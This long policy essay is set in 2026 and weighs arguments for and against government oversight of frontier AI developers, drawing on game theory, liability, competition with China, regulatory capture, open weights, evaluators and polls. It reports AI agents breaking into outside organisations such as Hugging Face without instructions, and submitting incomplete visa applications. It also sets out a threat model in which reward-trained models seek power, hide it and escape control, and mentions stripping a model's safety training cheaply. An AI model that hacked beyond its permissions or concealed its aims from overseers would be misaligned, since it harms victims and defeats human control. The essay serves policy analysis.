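| Heron's maker cuts corners | 140, 40 | 70, 70 |

Heron's maker earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gains $40 million if the rival is careful and $30 million if the rival cuts corners too. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had been careful. They earn less because neither gets ahead and both have more accidents to pay for.

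Now add a referee that catches a corner-cutter with probability q and imposes a penalty F. The penalty includes any profit the company loses from a delayed launch. If cutting corners would otherwise gain the company g, its expected gain is now g − qF, so being careful pays when:

q × F > g

With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $160 million to outweigh the $40 million gain. A $140 million penalty, with an expected cost of $35 million, would deter a company whose rival was cutting corners, but not one whose rival was careful. So one of the two would probably still cheat.

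New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would change nothing here, even if the state caught every offender. The EU could fine a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion up to $300 million, which would be enough if it caught more than about 13% of corner-cutters and imposed the full fine.

False alarms weaken the incentive to be careful. If the referee also penalises careful companies with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f) × F > g. If it punished careful and careless companies equally often, even a very large fine would give companies no reason to be careful.

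Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on 13 September that they should "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission. In the post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and that companies already lose customers and face lawsuits when their models misbehave. If these losses reduced a corner-cutting company's profit by more than $40 million, no referee would be needed to resolve the dilemma in the table. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such pressure can work.

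But customers can punish companies only for what they find out about. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, and the *New York Times* reported this only in the autumn. A duopoly doesn't remove the problem either, since the problem in the table arises with only two companies. Two companies could agree to be careful more easily than ten could, but each would still need a way to check that the other was keeping the agreement.

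### People outside the company bear most of the harm

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". A developer keeps the profit from a risky decision, while strangers may suffer much of the damage. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf called the attack a "wake-up call" and expects such attacks to become one of the most common kinds.

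The usual reply is that companies already have a reason to prevent harm because victims can sue. This works well for damage the company can afford. But suppose a shortcut creates a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage, roughly the scale Amodei fears from a network of hijacked computers. The expected harm is $5 billion. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

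Compulsory insurance would cover some of the harm that a company couldn't repay itself. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared pool. Together these would provide about $16 billion. But a bad accident could cost more than that, and Congress also requires reactors to have licences. The argument for oversight therefore justifies some action before an accident, at least for harms too large for a company to repay.

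### Companies know more than the public

Sacks, who opposes regulation, made this point in the same September post, when he told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab." If a presidential adviser can't tell how dangerous an unreleased model is, customers and insurers probably can't either. They can't reward the more careful developer without knowing which one it is.

A sceptic could accept this and still oppose a government veto, because disclosure is the obvious remedy for secrecy. Publication alone would not be enough, though, because a developer can't safely publish a method for getting round its filters on biological weapons. Someone outside the company therefore needs to see the unredacted version. Compulsory incident reports would also help, and Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force has cited the visa applications as a reason to consider them.

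### Some harms cannot be undone

Musk's 2017 argument that regulation after a disaster would come too late depends on the odds. Suppose a review delays a model by a month, which costs $1 billion, and catches 60% of models that would cause a $500 billion disaster. It is worth doing if the chance p that the model would cause one satisfies:

0.6 × p × $500 billion > $1 billion, so p > 1 in 300

Nobody can measure p accurately, and much of the disagreement between Musk and the sceptics is over whether it is above or below a figure like this.

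Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people could die if a model that speeds up medical research is delayed by a month. But officials can end a review early if it proves pointless, whereas stolen or openly published weights can't be retrieved. That difference supports a short check before an irreversible step much better than it supports an indefinite ban. Laws can be hard to undo too, so Congress could set an expiry date on any power to review models.

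### Do officials know enough?

Musk doubts that someone in government "who doesn't have a deep technical understanding" can judge whether to release a model. Amodei partly agrees, writing that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs and that even developers guess badly. A company that sets its safety requirements in advance, he says, may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on ones that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. Anthropic has seen this happen with its own policy.

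Drug regulation shows why an official doesn't need to know as much as the company they oversee. In September 1960 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer, an application to sell thalidomide. The manufacturer knew the drug far better than she did, but the law required the company to show that the drug was safe, and she kept asking for better evidence. Thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies by the time companies abroad withdrew it in late 1961, but Kelsey's delay spared the United States most of that harm.

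Kelsey was a doctor with a PhD in pharmacology, so her case doesn't support leaving oversight to people without expertise. In AI, CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, though it underestimated them at first. The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June is better evidence for Musk's argument, because officials never published a technical justification that others could check. His argument is good against detailed rules that Congress locks in for years and against an understaffed agency, but weaker against requiring a company to produce its evidence.

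### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Alberto reports that Trump says "whoever wins AI wins". Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that in June Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months. In July Sacks said that Hassabis's plan had merit, but in August he compared the proposed standards body to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products.

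A delay of years would wipe out an American lead of six to nine months in released models. But most of the time needed to develop a new drug is spent on trials in patients, and the FDA normally aims to judge a completed application in about ten months. A 30-day review would delay each American model's public release by up to a month. These delays would not add up, because the developer could train its next model during the review. The lead would shrink to about five to eight months.

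A better objection is that models could wait in a queue for review. If an agency could review 10 models a year and companies submitted 12, six would be waiting after three years. The next model submitted would then wait about seven months for its review to begin. That delay could use up the whole lead, so the agency would need enough staff and a firm deadline for each review.

A slowdown in research would set American companies back more than a review would. If they worked at three-quarters of their normal speed for a year and Chinese companies did not, their lead would shrink by three months. Amodei wants to make up for this with tighter controls on chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* tests his plan against a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, and places it in a scenario where the leader pauses and the laggard sprints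 to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. China may be far from that point, since its state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold the country back.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China has been catching up while the United States has had hardly any federal AI regulation. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Those checks are largely about political content, but they show that a country can require approval and still compete. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, thinks Congress can guard against the gravest threats without harming America's lead, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants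 to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The China argument is therefore a strong one against a one-sided slowdown or an open-ended review, but it gives little reason to oppose incident reports or sealed test environments, which need not delay a launch.

### Do rules protect the biggest companies?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson says "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he thinks they want "barriers to entry" to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan. The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of this theory in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

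The simplest mechanism is a fixed compliance cost. If audits, lawyers and security staff cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $500 million spends 4%.

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar tools by 15% in the week after the law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

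Banking shows how easily people can overstate the harm regulation does. More than 100 new banks opened in the United States in a typical year between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened in the next five years. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that low interest rates and weak demand explained at least three-quarters of the fall, though many bankers blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis.

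Privacy rules cover millions of businesses, while most proposals for frontier AI would cover a handful. However, a company may avoid growing past a size threshold like Anthropic's. France places extra duties on firms with 50 employees, and unusually many firms stay at 49. Hassabis's test-based threshold makes sense for safety, but it would impose the fixed cost on the small developers Ferguson worries about. Public money could pay for such a company's first review.

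Ferguson and Sacks also disagree about how competitive the industry is. Sacks calls it a duopoly whose lead is said to be growing, which would mean that two companies came to dominate without any licensing system to protect them. Ferguson called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" in August and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, newcomers have a real chance, but badly designed rules could spoil it.

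Ferguson's suspicion is most justified about the antitrust exemption, which would let the leaders agree on how fast to compete. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and an industry that avoids regulation altogether has also got its way. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep companies from writing their own tests, but it applies to a voluntary accord as much as to a law.

### Could open-weight developers comply?

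Meta cannot monitor or switch off the copies of Muse Glimmer that people have downloaded. A law that made developers monitor every user or recall a faulty model would in effect ban open-weight releases. Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun think this would be a serious loss, because open models stop a few companies from controlling the technology and let outsiders study it.

The objection that open-weight developers cannot comply with oversight is right about duties that apply after release, but these developers can comply with many others. They can test a model before publishing it, seal their test environments and report break-ins. California's SB 1047 originally seemed to require a shutdown switch for every copy of a model. Its author amended the requirement to cover only copies under the developer's control.

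Tests before release matter more for open models because users can strip out the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A tester should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards. Some models would fail that test but pass if a company ran them on its own computers with safeguards in place. The same limit on risk would restrict open developers more, because their models are harder to control.

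The short gap between closed and open models also limits what any national referee could achieve. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using a different measure, it put the gap at about three months. Peter Haigh puts it at four to six months for hacking. Blocking a dangerous closed model might therefore give defenders only a few months before someone published an equally capable open one, perhaps in China. The delay could be somewhat longer if the open model's developer relied on the closed model's answers for training.

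### Is the danger speculative?

LeCun and Jensen Huang think talk of catastrophe goes far beyond the evidence. Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). They can point to earlier false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of this.

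Amodei now agrees that calls for a pause were premature in 2023. He compares studying the dangers of that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Detailed rules written then would probably have addressed the wrong problems.

By late 2026, whether the arguments hold depends on the danger in question. AI hacking is no longer speculative, because agents have broken into real organisations without instructions to do so. Sacks himself warned Amodei and Altman that they could face "massive product-liability exposure" over a truly damaging cyberattack, which suggests he does not consider one far-fetched. For biological weapons, the evidence still comes mostly from tests rather than attacks, and human extinction remains a forecast.

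An agency can require a sealed test environment without settling the extinction debate. But the weaker the evidence for a danger, the harder it is to justify stopping a product. LeCun and Huang therefore have a better case against a licence based on hypothetical harms than against rules that respond to the summer's break-ins.

### Could approval turn into censorship?

Sacks raised another objection on a podcast after the November elections. He expects Democrats to create a federal AI department whose officials would demand changes to models over "disinformation" before approving them. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) links this to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies during the pandemic, which Google's parent company later called "unacceptable and wrong".

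This danger exists whichever party is in power. An official who can delay a product worth billions can obtain favours without issuing an order. But the government didn't need a new law to take Anthropic's models offline in June, so declining to pass one offers little protection. A statute could limit officials to a few named dangers, as Amodei proposes, make them publish their reasons and let a judge overrule them. By contrast, Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants a single agency that could inspect companies, block releases and order a shutdown. The broader the grounds for using such powers, the more seriously Congress should take Sacks's warning.

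### Are existing laws enough?

Trump says the government already has adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Clayton makes a similar argument, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His task force is studying how to apply existing liability laws to AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). These laws have the advantage that nobody has to predict which danger will matter. California sued OpenAI without waiting for a new statute.

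But a lawsuit normally needs a victim who knows what happened, and two of the first three victims of Anthropic's models had noticed nothing. If someone used a model to make a pathogen, the victims might never learn which model had helped. Ferguson says the FTC's AI enforcement has concentrated on companies that exaggerate what their products can do, a focus that would miss a developer who describes a dangerous model truthfully.

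Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Liability deters a company that expects to be caught and can pay damages, while a regulator's inspection may find the fault before anyone is hurt. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary both ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, Lina Khan, has also called on Congress to act. She told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

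LeCun would regulate the uses of AI but not research. That approach suits many ordinary problems. Regulators can hold a bank responsible for rejecting a loan, whichever model it used, and a hospital can test a diagnostic tool on its own patients' records. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used them, so a rule that covered only customers' use would have applied too late.

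## How do researchers and civil society differ from the companies?

Most of the people cited in the previous section run a company, invest in one or hold office. Academics, campaigners and trade unions usually have less money at stake, though they compete for donations, members and attention. They disagree with one another about as much as with the companies.

### Scientists who want a stronger referee

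In September 2026 more than 100 experts signed an open letter asking every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, the arrangement Amodei proposed that month. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026) lists their conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, control what they publish and see whatever senior employees can see. Their pay should not depend on their findings, and the company should not be able to retaliate against them. The signatories also want other kinds of outside oversight.

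METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close, although the company can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's terms, which it agreed with four organisations on 16 November, are much further away. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through them:

- *Apollo Research* will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI vouches for the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
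- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR had also asked to study internal incidents.
- *Transluce* has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- *Goodfire* will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which makes it an odd choice of independent evaluator, even though Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

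Mowshowitz welcomes the work but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Companies choose their evaluators, so the evaluators can't easily insist on better terms. Some existing contracts also let a company block the publication of confidential information, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. This is a good reason to write the September conditions into law. Yoshua Bengio has a similar worry and demands a fixed route from voluntary to compulsory review.

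On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called more specifically for an international body to set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks. Developers would at first keep such models *air-gapped*, with no connection to outside networks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that LeCun did not sign and blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering failures.

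The signatories partly agree with him. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. The main dispute is whether companies will fix such lapses without outside pressure. Four leading developers had similar failures within a few months, so the scientists have the stronger case. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, but the act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

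An international body would still need the American government's co-operation. Two days before the scientists published their letter, the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Washington could block another foreign tester in the same way unless it had agreed by treaty not to.

In September 2025, many of the same scientists were among more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, who called for a treaty setting international "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed but their chief executives did not. The signatories didn't specify the lines, though many had backed a 2024 statement that proposed banning autonomous cyberattacks,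 among other things. With weeks left before the deadline, there is no such treaty, and several companies' models have broken into outside systems.

### Campaigners who want development to stop

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. Signatories want a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably. They fear economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and human extinction. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported over 1,500 early signatories, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon.

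The signatories disagree with the companies mainly about the burden of proof. Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model unless an agency found a reason to stop it, whereas the statement would bar anyone from building a superintelligent system until scientists were satisfied it would be safe. Russell, who signed, denies that this is a ban "in the usual sense" and calls it a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

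Russell's description is fair if scientists could realistically reach a consensus. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, still disagree about whether the danger is real. Without a definition of how much agreement is enough, a few dissenters could keep the ban in place indefinitely, or a committee that wanted it lifted could lift it early.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that has worked on AI risk for more than 20 years, has filled in far more of the detail. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, took 36 times as many operations as the treaty would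 allow. Sixteen chips would take a long time to reach the limit in secret:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14 operations a second) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The limit alone would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the requirement continued to halve every eight months, a developer could train a model as capable as Heron within the limit in about three and a half years. MIRI therefore also wants to ban research that would make AI training more efficient. Inspectors can count chips, but this ban would be harder to enforce because someone with a laptop can do useful research. Any government that stayed out of the treaty would also gain from the others' restraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike, but few governments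 would promise to attack a nuclear power.

MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. But its proposal follows from its premise that building superintelligence with today's methods would probably kill everyone. If that is true, a one-month review before each release would achieve very little. The closest proposal in Congress is the ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put forward in September. Companies that broke it would have to shut down, and individual developers would face 20-year prison terms, according to Common Dreams.

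### Campaigners who put present harms first

Other researchers object that the companies' plans leave out the people AI is already hurting. In June 2023, a few weeks after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction, more than 150 academics and policy specialists replied through the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They pointed to flawed algorithms that deny people healthcare and language models that spread misinformation. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes them as saying "we already have tools" to make the technology safer. In March 2025, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking governments for rules against bias and discrimination in AI.

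In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two other organisations turned this view into a proposal for "zero trust" AI governance. Regulators would first enforce existing laws strictly. Congress would then add simple prohibitions that are hard to evade, and companies would have to prove at every stage that their systems were not harmful. AI Now distrusts audits that companies can influence, and sees the size of the largest technology firms as part of the danger. Zuckerberg also warns about concentrated power, but AI Now would address it by restraining large companies such as Meta.

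Trade unions want a say over AI at work. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, launched a programme in October 2025 that includes collective bargaining over new technology. California unions backed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone, and the Teamsters have campaigned for a human driver in every heavy self-driving truck. Public Citizen, a consumer group, demanded in November 2025 that OpenAI withdraw its video generator Sora 2, because users could make convincing fakes of real people.

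None of the referees that company heads have proposed would deal with any of this. A test for biological weapons can't show whether a hiring program rejects older applicants. Preemption could make matters worse if it overrode state laws on deepfakes or hiring as well as those on catastrophic risk, as the Senate negotiators' draft might.

Many in this camp go further and claim that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of that claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate ones. This result is good evidence about newspaper readers, but politicians have limited time and may prefer to act on problems that cost employers nothing. Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, in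 September 2025 and vetoed the unions' bill on automated firing two weeks later. He objected that the second bill was too broad, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the first displaced it.

The same decision can also set back both causes. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had told partner scientists to remove the phrases "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their work, according to *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Hendrix, 2025). Some people also support both causes. Buolamwini signed the September letter on evaluators, and Alondra Nelson, who signed the 2023 reply, was one of the four outside experts on the panel behind California's November 2026 report.

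### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise behind most of the proposals. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world about as much, and as gradually, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building useful products with it and getting people to use those products. Companies can speed up the first, but hospitals, courts and factories change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this gives society time to find problems and respond.

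They also think that controlling models is a poor way to prevent misuse, because the user's intent is often unclear from the request. Someone who asks for a persuasive email to a company's staff may be a marketing manager, or a criminal who will add a harmful link afterwards. Email filters and staff training can stop the attack whichever model wrote the text.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer *resilience*, meaning defences that limit the damage after something goes wrong. They warn that restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would create single points of failure, since everyone would depend on the same few systems. They mainly oppose licensing and limits on who may build or use a model, but they support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

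The best-known reply came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change. Its members argued that AI companies can use AI to improve AI without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. In November 2025, the two sides published a joint article in which they agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until systems became far more capable, that such systems would not be normal if they arrived within a few years, and that governments should watch for secret automated research.

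The events of summer 2026 support parts of both arguments. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, as a resilient organisation should, and better-sealed test environments would have prevented several of the break-ins. But the attacks happened before any customer had adopted the models, so slow adoption offered no protection. Resilience also works much better against some dangers than others. A company can fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it, but even the fastest vaccine programmes take months. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing is therefore stronger when the concern is a model's hacking ability than when it is the model's knowledge of pathogens.

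### Warnings from inside the companies

AI company employees know things that outside critics don't, but many own shares in their employers. In late July 2026, 1,224 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah, according to Finance.ua's *Понад 1000 співробітників OpenAI, Anthropic, Google і Meta закликали США уповільнити розвиток*. The signatories warned that automated research might speed up AI development "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

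In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks so many people could sign because this request didn't require them to agree on how soon or how severe the danger was. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it shows no great split between staff and management. It also can't show what employees who didn't sign believe.

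Jacob Coxon went much further when he resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His post had more than 170 million views within a week, according to MPR News' *St. Thomas AI ethics expert* (2026). Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, agreed and added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Both were describing colleagues' opinions, which an anonymous staff survey could measure properly. Manjeet Rege of the University of St. Thomas told MPR News that some of the extreme scenarios are "very speculative" but that the underlying concern is legitimate.

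In the same week Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined its non-profit board. The next day he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of AI causing a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it enough. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, sets out his reasoning in steps:

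1. AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research, with each generation designing a better one.
2. Six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine or so years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
3. Training by reward can encourage models to seek power and hide what they are doing, and faster progress would leave less time to notice.
4. If people build superintelligence without more reliable ways to align it with human aims, they will probably lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

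Christiano admits that the evidence for the first two steps is uncertain. Chip shortages or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could slow the process. He took the job because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially, and he asks outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, so he has more power than most critics.

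Employees may hesitate to speak to outsiders. By November OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face inquiry. The stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched evaluators haggle with OpenAI for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger internally or to the authorities, but not if they share the same information with an outside evaluator.

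### What do the public and AI researchers want?

Polls with differently worded questions find that most Americans favour more AI regulation. Early in 2026, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 80% support for a federal power to block a risky system. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% said companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release, but the question mentioned no cost or delay, and Demand Progress campaigns for stricter rules.

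Public support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's over no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but they preferred compulsory safety standards over the ban, by 66% to 21%. The first result alone would make the Superintelligence Statement look popular, but the second suggests that most voters would accept a referee instead. The institute itself wants stricter rules, so it deserves credit for publishing both results.

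In September, a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options and found that 30% wanted to pause development of powerful AI and 47% wanted to slow it, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The same month, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Whether there is "strong public buy-in", one of the Superintelligence Statement's two conditions, would therefore depend a great deal on how pollsters worded the question.

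| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | How much government has done to regulate AI | 65% "too little" |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, same survey | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or compulsory standards | 21% to 66% |
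| Verasight, July 2026 | 1,690 adults | Federal power to block a risky system | 80% in favour |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Pause, slow, keep the same pace or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Pace is too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

Poll results on state laws need similar care. The AI Policy Institute calls preemption its least popular proposal because only 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50% would let states act only until Congress passes a federal law, which is close to what OpenAI proposes. Just 20% would let states keep their own rules even after that.

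Polls also differ on competition with China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of people in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China. In the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half gave competing with China a high priority, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Part of the gap may come from AP-NORC counting only people who called the goal "extremely" or "very" important. Quinnipiac also found that 81% put safety before innovation, but it didn't ask people to choose between safety and beating China, the choice Trump says the country faces.

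Support for the scientists' international body looks less secure. In May about 60% of Democrats wanted to co-ordinate AI policy with other countries and about 60% of Republicans preferred to act independently, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). When the AI Policy Institute asked only whether people supported co-ordinating with allies on standards, 49% of Republicans said they did.

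The polls also conflict on whether older or younger people are more concerned about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The institute recruited from opt-in online panels, which may have attracted young people who like technology, but the questions also differed.

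Even with wide support, voters may not punish a politician who does nothing. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll was taken before the attack on Hugging Face, so the 6% figure may have risen since.

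Voters also trust the companies much less than they trust the idea of regulation. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many wanted it to protect workers, but the company heads' proposals for a referee address only human control.

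AI researchers and the public have similar views on regulation. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, and 56% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Among the general public, 58% said the same. Experts seemed to differ more by employer. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

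The wording of a question also affects experts' answers. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was 5% among those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, but 10% among those asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI. The second outcome is only one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely. The experts' figures are therefore probably no more precise than the company heads' estimates. Neither survey shows how researchers' views have changed since the break-ins of 2026.
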